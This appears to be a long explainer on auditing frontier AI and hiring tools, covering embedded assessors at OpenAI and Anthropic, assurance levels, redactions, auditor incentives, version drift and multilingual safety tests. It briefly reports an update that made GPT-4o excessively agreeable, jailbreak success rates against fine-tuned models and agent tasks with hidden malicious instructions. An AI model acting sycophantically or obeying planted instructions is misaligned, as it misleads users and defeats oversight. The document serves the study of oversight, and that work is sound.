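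A stricter rule applies to what employees say. Apollo may publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team switched off a monitor for a week. If Apollo can find the gap in the logs, it can report it. Otherwise, it needs OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits the conclusions. A company has a legitimate reason to want hearsay checked before publication, but this rule also gives it a say over whether Apollo can publish the kind of evidence that interviews are meant to produce.

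Assessors may also have less access to employees than the word "embedded" suggests. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

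Mowshowitz considers the programme valuable and the assessors well chosen, but he thinks it falls well short of what Altman promised. To him, Goodfire's part looks more like contract work than an assessment, and the fact that it was mainly for OpenAI's own researchers supports his view. Helping a developer debug its training is useful, but it doesn't give outsiders an independent opinion on whether the training is safe, so a scorecard shouldn't count it as one.

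Apollo, Transluce and METR did secure the right to disclose how the restrictions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will also list which access requests OpenAI approved or declined. Readers can then tell which questions the assessors answered and which they were unable to ask.

### Four levels of assurance

All of these arrangements can be called audits, which is a good argument for grading them. *Frontier AI Auditing*, led by the audit research institute AVERI and published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Contributors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper, so some of the organisations it would grade helped define the levels.

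| Level | Evidence | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information that the company provides | Mainly how a particular system behaves | The best existing practice; proposed as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements | How the company as a whole handles its risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
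| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, across the relevant systems and processes | The same, with greater confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to test whether the company is deceiving the auditor | That no materially significant deception took place | Not yet feasible |

The non-public information can include the model's internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews. How much of it an auditor needs depends on the audit's scope and level. Under the proposal, auditors would examine the whole company because a model that never reaches customers can still cause harm, for instance if someone steals it or it misbehaves while employees use it.

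On this scale, METR's work at Anthropic drew on much of the evidence that AAL-2 calls for, including internal records and interviews. But it addressed only one question, and AAL-2 would also cover matters such as information security and misuse. Transluce's six-week pilot looks closer to AAL-1, since it covered one type of test on a few models. These placements are rough because a level describes a complete audit, and neither assessment was meant to be one.

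Current audits are far from AAL-4. Cryptographic seals and protected processors can tie a score to a model, but they can't show that the company has handed over every model or every score. To rule out deception, an auditor needs a way to discover what is missing, such as records of computing power that the company could not have edited, and must then account for how all of that computing power was used.

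### The White House accord

Anthropic and OpenAI have linked their assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The accord calls on its six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) to monitor risks, establish internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether those controls work, and have an independent board committee oversee the findings.

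It contained no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| By | Each company will |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
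| 31 January 2027 | have adopted minimum internal standards for them |
| 31 January 2027 | try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

The commitments are voluntary, and Stan points out that auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The order of the deadlines is awkward, because the auditor arrives a month before the standards have to exist. The standards are also internal, so unless the companies agree on common ones, an auditor may check each company against rules that company wrote.

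The White House indicated that the controls should monitor the models' alignment in critical areas and ensure that models do not access digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. An auditor could turn that into a testable criterion, for example by checking whether an alarm goes off when a model in a test environment tries to reach a forbidden server, but somebody still has to decide how many attempts the controls may miss.

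Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and stricter requirements for auditors would probably bring it business. The article discloses this.

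The objection is valid regardless of who makes it. The assessments already under way range from eleven weeks of company records and interviews to a six-week review of selected tests, and the accord's published dates do not distinguish between them. Goodfire's work for OpenAI's own researchers might also count. A buyer who reads in January that all six companies have "hired an external auditor" will learn very little.

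Desai's remedy is less certain. She wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, undergo independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, be accredited. Disclosure would cost little and could start at once. Formal qualifications carry more risk, because a rule written around established assurance firms might shut out the small research groups that understand frontier models best. Desai acknowledges that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes tiered accreditation with endorsements for specialities, which would suit this division of skills better than a single licence.

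Anthropic has published its own criteria, which say that evaluators should have expertise in testing frontier models, including how tests go wrong, and should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to this standard. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies provide access and free tokens, which METR also uses for research and engineering. Anthropic's criteria are sensible, but it can change them, and the other five signatories need not adopt them.

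### Confidentiality and the missing evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) places a redaction notice before its findings. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR is allowed to disclose where Anthropic removed evidence and whether a conclusion depended on it, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Brinsa, METR still concedes that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

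Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers go faster. This is a stronger argument than ordinary commercial secrecy, because if the danger lies in AI research accelerating, a report explaining how Anthropic sped up its own research could make the danger worse. Details of security weaknesses could likewise help attackers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

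But the same redactions protect the company's lead over its competitors, and an outsider cannot tell which motive led to a particular redaction. They also keep the public from catching the assessor's mistakes. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might well have read it differently. The estimate of "about twice as fast" is better supported than a company's own statement, because an independent group saw the evidence and put its name to the result. But it does not fully demonstrate compliance, because no outsider can repeat the analysis.

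Audit findings withheld from the public can still be shared with others. Under the DSA, the complete audit report goes to regulators who can investigate and impose fines, and the company has to justify what it removed from the public version. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a board committee that is independent of OpenAI's management but is still part of the organisation being assessed. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving full reports to boards and executives and, in some cases, regulators. A second team of qualified outsiders, bound by the same confidentiality, could also review the evidence withheld from the public and publish whether it agrees with the first team.

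Redactions can also become unnecessary with time, since a training method that gives one company an advantage in November 2026 may be common knowledge a year later. A developer could agree in advance to review every redaction after twelve months and release whatever no longer needs protection. Assessors would then know that their reasoning might become public, and companies would have to think harder about what they asked assessors to remove.

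## Auditors' incentives: a field experiment and cases of failed certification

Companies usually choose and pay the auditors who assess them, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. How much this distorts audit reports is hard to measure, because outsiders rarely know what an honest report would have contained. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured it in a two-year experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Firms there normally chose and paid their own auditors, as most companies do when their AI systems are audited.

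### The audits before the experiment

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases.

The safeguards were strict on paper. Members of each audit team needed scientific degrees, and the regulator had to recertify the team every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

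Prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480), but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000.

### What the researchers changed

The study covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

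- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and the factories had to accept them.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

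Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories in the old system. The auditors there did not know this would happen, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reported readings with the colleges' own.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that were just below the legal limit (75 to 100 per cent of it) | 73% | 39% |
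| Colleges' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: how far auditors overstated the share of compliant readings | 29 points | 5 points |

A cluster of readings just below the limit does not prove cheating, since factories might clean up just enough to comply. The colleges' readings ruled out that explanation. Under the old system, auditors reported 7 per cent of factories as over the limit for particles, while the colleges found 59 per cent.

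Many audit firms worked in both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at factories in the reformed system than at factories in the other. The improvement therefore didn't depend on more honest auditors joining the reformed system.

### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at the reformed factories than at those in the old system. The dirtiest factories accounted for nearly all of the fall, most of which was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty factories in the old system raised the estimate, and capping the most extreme readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

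Accurate reports mainly changed the behaviour of factories that had reason to fear punishment, probably because the regulator was much more likely to impose or threaten severe penalties for large violations. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

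The reform did not increase the number of factories that submitted audits. Roughly 30 per cent of factories in each group submitted none in a typical year. New York City's hiring law has a similar problem with missing audits, which better incentives for auditors would not solve on their own.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts of the reform as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution at the reformed factories jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests the bonus mattered. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus's timing, so this evidence is weaker than the main result. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, but warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions.

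### Which parts AI regulators could copy

| Part of the reform | A version for the CV tool | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A regulator draws the auditor from an approved list | The list may be very short |
| Central payment | Providers pay the regulator, which pays the auditor | Someone has to set fees for very different systems |
| Unannounced repeat checks | A second auditor reruns version 3 on the same 2,000 CVs | The provider has to keep that version and the data |
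| Pay for accuracy | The auditor earns more if the rerun gives the same result | Many audit questions have no agreed right answer |

Repeat checks would be the easiest part to copy. They suit software better than chimneys in one respect, because emissions change from day to day, while a fixed version of a tool may give exactly the same answers again. Rerunning the CV test would also cost little, but repeating an assessment like METR's at Anthropic would cost far more.

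Random assignment is practical for common products such as hiring tools, provided enough auditors are competent to check them. It would make little difference for frontier models if only three or four organisations could audit them. Auditors also need time to learn how a complex client operates, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them to such clients for more than one year.

The central fund that paid auditors in Gujarat consisted of money raised for the study, so the experiment doesn't show how well a compulsory levy on the audited companies would work. A flat fee could tempt auditors to skimp on the most complicated systems. Under the AI Act, the provider pays the notified body directly rather than through a central fund.

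The effect on honesty might be smaller for AI because the measurements are less settled. In Gujarat, the auditors and the colleges used the same equipment at the same points in the factory and compared the result with a fixed limit, so an auditor who wanted to help a client had to report a false number. The auditor of the CV tool could help the provider without falsifying anything, by reporting the impact ratio of 0.93 for the shortlist and leaving out the 0.65 for interviews. A second auditor who reran the test would confirm the 0.93, and would also have to review the first auditor's choice of what to measure to catch the omission.

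Paying auditors for accuracy could do harm where the audit depends on judgement. If two auditors assess whether recruiters really oversee the tool, and the first earns more when they agree, the first has a reason to write what the second is likely to write and would lose money by reporting something unusual. The bonus should cover only results that a second auditor can reproduce.

How much honest audits change behaviour also depends on the law. In Gujarat, the dirtiest factories risked closure. In New York City, an employer that publishes a low impact ratio can legally keep using the audited tool, so a more honest audit might change only what the public knows.

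### The PIP implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). According to the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, criminal investigators established that PIP had used the undeclared gel from October 2002. PIP kept its certificates until the authorities uncovered the fraud in March 2010.

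PIP's appointed notified body, the German certification company TÜV Rheinland, audited PIP's quality system under the EU's medical devices directive. TÜV Rheinland argues in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that the rules required it to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished implants. PIP had given the auditors extensive documents about the declared gel and hidden all evidence of the other gel. French criminal courts convicted PIP's managers and accepted that TÜV Rheinland was itself a victim of the fraud.

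A German woman, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the directive required. In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the EU court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine implants or read the manufacturer's business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, the body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court added that the notified body's work is meant to protect patients, but left national law to determine when they can claim compensation.

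German and French courts then reached opposite results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2017 that TÜV Rheinland had fulfilled its duties and could rely on PIP's documents (Langenbucher 2026, *AI Gatekeepers*).

The French cases took longer. In 2013, a commercial court in Toulon awarded each claimant €3,000. An appeal court reversed that judgment in 2015, and the Cour de cassation annulled the reversal in 2018. According to a government answer published by the French National Assembly, the appeal court had failed to examine whether PIP's accounts would have revealed a problem with the quantities of approved gel. The case went to Paris, where the appeal court held the certifier liable in May 2021, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010 (Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*).

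In its main ruling of 25 May 2023, the Cour de cassation (2023) set out the warning signs. The auditors had access to accounts showing that PIP bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it made, and none in 2004. They had also repeatedly found serious deviations in sterilisation and complaint handling. These signs justified an unannounced visit, but auditors from the French subsidiary instead played down the deviations, recommended keeping the certificate and grew steadily closer to the manufacturer. The court also found it contradictory to start the liability only from September 2006, since the gel purchases had been suspicious before then.

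*Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*, in Le Quotidien du Médecin, reported that the court had definitively confirmed the certifier's liability. TÜV Rheinland instead stressed that the court had quashed the earlier judgments in whole or in part and sent the case to Lyon, and that a further appeal was possible. The ruling clearly supports liability for ignoring warning signs, but it did not settle every claim or the compensation due.

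Anyone who compared the amount of gel bought with the number of implants made would have seen the fraud. EU rules on medical devices now require notified bodies to make unannounced visits. AI auditors can make similar comparisons between records. If the provider of the CV tool billed the bank for 2,600 CVs last year but gave the auditor a log of 2,000, the auditor should find out what happened to the other 600 before calculating any gap between men and women.

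### Credit ratings and the pull of the client's business

An auditor can also favour a client in its judgements, without inventing a figure or overlooking a fraud. Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and the borrowers commonly pay for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of such judgements. In one, Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams within the same agency that rated complex bundles of debt. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the ratings team, which was closer to the business side, and the differences between the teams' assessments predicted later downgrades.

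Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake with the company it was rating.

These studies may be a better guide to AI audits than the pollution readings, because assessing human oversight or risk management also requires judgement. But neither study assigned clients or payment at random, so other differences between the teams and agencies could explain part of the results.

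### Causes and frequency

The Gujarat experiment is strong causal evidence because factories were randomly assigned to the reformed system, and the same audit firms behaved differently in the two groups. It supports the claim that the reforms as a package made auditors more truthful in one heavily industrial state over two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that in the longer run the colleges might begin to collude with the auditors they check.

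The PIP case cannot isolate a cause in this way. The auditors grew closer to the manufacturer over time, which fits the idea that clients capture their auditors, but careless work and a directive that did not require surprise visits could also explain the failure. The case proves that a certificate can survive for years while the product differs from its documents, even when the certifier is an experienced, officially designated body.

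None of this evidence shows how often AI audits fail. Even the 29-point figure is only a rough guide to Gujarat, because the researchers gave priority to old-system factories whose auditors also worked in the reformed system. PIP became famous because the failure was so serious, and a collection of scandals leaves out the certificates that were right and the wrong ones that nobody discovered. A regulator could estimate how often AI audits fail by having a second team repeat a random sample of finished ones.

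### Accreditation, rotation and review

Langenbucher, a law professor in Frankfurt, proposes accrediting AI auditors on the model of the EU's notified bodies. Under the AI Act, these bodies must be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. They may not sell consultancy that could compromise their judgement, and they need competent staff, sound internal procedures and liability insurance. These requirements do not apply to the consultancies that help providers with self-assessment.

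She argues for stricter entry rules because reputation alone may not keep AI auditors honest. Traditional auditors have a reputation to lose, which should discourage them from covering up for one client. A new AI audit firm has no such reputation yet and may find it profitable to attract clients with lenient reports. An established accounting firm has the reputation, but it may also want to sell consulting to the company it audits.

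Accreditation would screen out some incompetent or conflicted auditors, but it is not enough. The auditors in Gujarat held official certification, and TÜV Rheinland was a notified body. Accredited firms and the authorities that supervise them also need experts, who are scarce. EU lawmakers originally planned to use notified bodies more widely for high-risk AI, but retreated partly because they did not want to make member states build up these bodies in a rush. Langenbucher cites a 2022 survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues in which practitioners supported compulsory audits but showed little enthusiasm for accrediting auditors.

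Rotating auditors has a similar weakness. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, since the next auditor also depended on the factory for work. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of compulsory rotation for company auditors, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 left it out. For AI, each new auditor also has to learn the system. Rotation makes more sense if the regulator, not the client, picks the next auditor.

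An easier change would be to make clients pay before they know the result. New York State's attorney general reached an agreement of this kind with the credit rating agencies in 2008. Clients who pay first can't threaten to withhold the fee, but they can still hire a different auditor next year if the result disappoints them.

Reviewing auditors' work addresses the problem more directly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the PCAOB, which decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. An AI regulator could start on a smaller scale by repeating a random tenth of the tests behind published scorecards.

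### Published methods

Under Langenbucher's second proposal, auditors would publish their testing methods and standards in general form, and each audited company would receive a short certificate or score. The public could then see what an auditor tests without learning how a particular company meets the requirements. Providers could prepare for the tests, and other auditors could improve on them.

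Auditors may object to publishing their methods because the methods are what they sell. Publishing methods could also lock them in before they mature. Langenbucher accepts both drawbacks because an opaque certificate makes it almost impossible to notice when an auditor has failed.

The auditors in Gujarat had a sound official procedure but often did not follow it. Publishing methods would expose a weak test but would not have exposed these auditors, so the short certificate should also give the results of any repeat check.

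### Liability

Under strict liability, an auditor would have to pay for harm from a certified system even if the auditor had made no mistake. Supporters of strict liability for financial gatekeepers point to the credit rating agencies' failures before the 2008 crisis, and some would cap the payments. The threat of liability might make auditors more careful, and victims would not need to prove negligence.

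Langenbucher argues against this for AI. Terms such as "fairness" have no settled legal meaning, so neither auditors nor insurers can predict which certificates a court will find wrong. Insurance would be expensive, and nervous auditors might demand far more from providers than the law does. It would also make little sense to have an auditor who examined only bias pay for a security failure. Auditors could protect themselves by turning away providers with new or risky systems, which are often the ones that most need an outside check.

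Liability for negligence avoids some of these problems, and the French ruling on PIP offers a workable test of whether the auditor saw signs that something was wrong and failed to follow them up. An auditor who noticed the 600 missing CVs and certified the tool anyway could expect to pay damages, but would be unlikely to be held liable if they had investigated and recorded the answer.

For now, people harmed by a certified AI system in the EU depend largely on national law to sue the auditor. The AI Act gives them no right to damages. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software, but it makes manufacturers liable, not certifiers. The harms it covers are injury, damaged property and lost data, so a rejected job applicant would probably gain nothing from it. Notified bodies must carry insurance, but the Act does not specify whether it has to cover claims from the public. Langenbucher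 thinks it more likely covers claims from the provider that hired the notified body.

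## Whether results carry over to other model versions, uses and languages

Even an honest auditor examines a system as it is on a particular day. The provider may later update the model, or a new customer may use it on different people in a different language. Whether the audit result still holds depends on what changed.

### What a test result is tied to

A model's public name refers to a service with many parts, and the provider can change most of them without changing the name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists the model's weights, the system prompt (standing instructions given before each user's input), the tools and data sources, the filters, and the hardware and software that run the model. A result also depends on who the users are, which language they use and when the test took place. For the CV tool, the consequences of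 a change depend on which part changes.

| Change | Example | What the auditor should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider retrains the model | Every test of behaviour |
| System prompt | A new line favours "recent experience", which may penalise career breaks | Every test of behaviour |
| Tools | New software extracts the text from CVs | The gap, and accuracy on unusual CV formats |
| Filter | The bank raises the cut-off from 70 to 80 | Only the shortlisting figures, recalculated from stored scores |
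| Population | The bank starts recruiting graduates | The gap, on graduates' CVs |
| Language | Applicants send CVs in French | Every test, in French |
| Date | Nobody knows of any change | A spot check |

Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim "bound" if the system's name refers to the same configuration wherever and whenever people rely on the claim. An unbound claim may be true of the system the auditor tested, but a later reader can't tell whether that system is the one now in use.

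Researchers examined the "system fingerprint" that OpenAI attaches to its models' answers, the most detailed label they could find. In 69,600 observations of six model names over two months, no name kept a stable enough fingerprint, not even those that include a date and are supposed to stay fixed. This is evidence that the fingerprint is an unreliable reference, but it doesn't show that the models behaved differently, because the fingerprint can change without any change in the answers.

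Some published hiring audits state the conditions they cover. Eightfold's *Responsible AI* page on its interview tool gives the date of the latest testing (May 2026), the period of the applicant data (2025) and the settings that affect the output (job descriptions, interview questionnaires and scoring criteria). An employer that writes its own questions therefore knows that its configuration may differ from the audited one. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* reports no evidence of disparate impact, based on six months of applications in the New York area for the five job profiles with the most applicants. A Chicago bank filling a rare specialist post can learn little from that result.

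### Different behaviour under the same name

The best-known early evidence of such changes comes from Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts that they found large changes on several tasks. They also put the same questions to the same version twice, and the answers differed in 2.8 or 7.0 per cent of cases. If the CV tool's decisions varied at the lower rate, 56 of its 2,000 decisions would differ on a rerun without any update. An auditor needs to know this background rate before attributing a difference to drift.

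In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. The company withdrew the update within four days, but the model's name never changed. Researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still applied. More recently, Kirgis and colleagues (cited in the same 2026 paper on drift) tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. OpenAI may point that name at updated versions, so the reversal doesn't necessarily mean that it broke a promise. But none of the drift studies reviewed in the paper reports how small a change its method could detect, and two measurements aren't enough to distinguish a lasting shift from a temporary one.

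Frequent measurement is better and can be very cheap. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the letter "x" and ask for one token. Some interfaces also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which measure how strongly the model favoured each one. These values fluctuate between identical requests, so the method compares averages from two periods. It then randomly reassigns all the measurements to the two periods many times and counts how often this produces a difference as large as the real one.

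To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models. The method gave a higher change score to an altered model than to an unaltered one 91.5 per cent of the time. A test with 100 algebra questions did so 87.8 per cent of the time, a difference within the margin of error, but hourly monitoring with that test would cost $332 a year, compared with 14 cents for the single-letter method.

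The researchers then monitored 189 interfaces from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. The rate was 2.2 suspected changes per interface per year at Fireworks, a company that hosts models, and 0.8 at Chutes, another host. If changes arrive at random at these rates, the chance that an interface stays unchanged between two annual audits is 11 per cent at Fireworks and 45 per cent at Chutes. Many of the changes may be harmless, because the method can also flag new hardware. The method also needs log probabilities, and only 23 per cent of the reachable interfaces on OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, returned them.

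### Testing whether an interface serves the named model

An auditor may also want to check whether the interface serves the model that the provider names. If the weights are public, the auditor can run a trusted copy and compare. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one answer per prompt from the interface and several from the copy, scores them all, and records where the interface's answer ranks. Over many prompts, the ranks spread evenly if both are the same model, so ranks that bunch together show that something differs. *API-TAIL* (2026) doesn't need answers from the copy. It calculates how likely the named model was to produce each of the interface's answers and counts the very unlikely ones.

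Such tests can miss model substitutions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examined an earlier method that compares two collections of texts. When a provider replaced a small model with a compressed version of itself, the method detected the change less than 20 per cent of the time, and often only about 5 per cent, which is its false alarm rate. Detection also fell to about 5 per cent when the provider used a substitute model for only a fifth of the answers. The tests can also report a substitution when there was none, because the same model can produce noticeably different text when different software runs it.

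*Ventor-QTest* (2026) adds that a test based on text alone can't prove which component changed or whether anyone intended the change. A mismatch is therefore a good reason to rerun the audit, but a poor basis for accusing a provider of cheating. A match is much weaker evidence than a cryptographic commitment to the model.

### Fine-tuning and safety scores

Customers also change models, often by fine-tuning them (training them further on the customer's own data). Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues warn in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) that this can remove a model's safeguards even if the new data contain nothing harmful. The bank could fine-tune a model on old job descriptions and weaken its resistance to dangerous requests without noticing.

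Tests of the customer's own task are unlikely to reveal that fine-tuning has made a model less safe. *SafeGene* (2026) presents an add-on that restores some of the lost safety, tested on five model families. On average, 28.4 per cent of attacks succeeded against fine-tuned models with the add-on, and 39.9 per cent succeeded against those without it. Accuracy on the customers' tasks was almost identical (90.12 and 90.06 per cent), so an auditor who measured only accuracy could not have told which models were safer.

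A safety test may give the wrong impression of what fine-tuning did. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters became much less harmful on one benchmark and more harmful on another after it was fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. Fraser and colleagues found that seemingly unimportant changes to the fine-tuning set-up also changed the safety scores. A provider that builds on another company's model should therefore not copy that model's safety grade onto its own scorecard. It should test the fine-tuned version on more than one benchmark and repeat the fine-tuning a few times to see how much the scores vary.

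### From the model to the application

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot examined finished applications. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), about half of the 33 participating organisations were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other jurisdictions. Twelve of the 17 applications served the deployers' own staff, and twelve had a human in the loop. The most common uses were summarising documents, answering questions using a company's own files and extracting data.

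The testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for harmful content. A benchmark can't show whether a chatbot answers correctly from one company's internal documents. They simulated unusual situations for ten applications, used application-specific data for nine, and deliberately attacked seven. Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or generating suitable test data.

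The organisers drew four lessons. Testers should test the risks that matter in the particular use, expect to build the test data, examine the steps inside the application as well as its output, and compare AI judges' assessments with people's. A hospital application that summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up care illustrates the first and third lessons. A general score for summary quality may give every fact the same weight, but a wrong number of polyps in a colonoscopy report can make the summary unusable. The testing firm therefore also compared the extracted facts with the correct ones and checked whether the extracted facts led to the right recommendation under the medical guidelines.

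These lessons come from practitioners' experience, not from measurements of how well the tests worked, because the organisers chose not to see the results. Most testers used only a few hundred cases. Catching a failure rate of 0.01 per cent with 99.99 per cent confidence takes about 92,000 prompts, not about 10,000 as a guest article in the report claims. With 10,000 prompts, there is only a 63 per cent chance of seeing such a failure even once.

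One of the 17 applications resembles the CV tool. It comes from Mind Interview, a Taiwanese company, and scores candidates' answers to an employer's three most important interview questions. The testing firm Fairly AI invented candidates of different sexes and races, gave them identical answers and calculated impact ratios, with 0.80 as the minimum (AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025)). Because the scores varied between runs, Fairly AI repeated the test and worked out how many runs it needed. The test can show whether a stated sex or race changes the score but, because the answers were identical, not whether the tool gives lower scores to the way some groups phrase real answers. The result for these three questions also may not hold for another employer's questions.

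### Several suppliers, one hiring decision

An application may combine parts from several companies. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (April 2026) that bias can arise from how these parts interact, so that every supplier passes its own test while the whole system fails. Their study reviews literature and law and contains no new measurements, but simple arithmetic supports the point.

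In an invented example, one company's software reads CVs and another's scores them. The first reads 96 per cent of men's CVs and 86 per cent of women's correctly and drops the rest, for a ratio of 0.90. The second shortlists 50 per cent of the men and 44 per cent of the women whose CVs it receives, for a ratio of 0.88. Both ratios are above the four-fifths (0.80) threshold. Together, the two systems shortlist 48 per cent of the men and 37.8 per cent of the women who applied, for a ratio of 0.79, which is below the threshold.

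Only someone with data from the whole process can see this. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe how each party lacks some of the information. The employer can't inspect the suppliers' algorithms, the suppliers don't know how the employer has set the cut-off, and a recruitment platform may hold applicant data that it has no duty to share. Even after someone finds a gap, the legally responsible employer may be unable to change the component that causes it. An employer could reduce the problem with contracts that require each supplier to announce updates and cooperate with tests of the combined system.

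They also note that fairness can shift while the software stays the same. A wave of layoffs may change who applies, and the employer then can't easily tell whether a new gap comes from the applicants or from a software update. To check, the employer can keep last year's CVs and run them through the current software. If the gap on those CVs is unchanged, the software is probably not the cause.

### Joint tests across languages

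National AI safety institutes and similar bodies have jointly tested the same models in several languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two chat models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with requests involving crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of agents carrying out tasks with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly fraudulent, and others were harmless but contained hidden malicious instructions or a risk of leaking personal data.

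| | Chat test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Size per language | Up to 699 prompts | 156 tasks |
| Average share of safe results, by model | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% and 23% |
| Disagreement between AI judges and people | Up to 18.9% | 15% to 41% |

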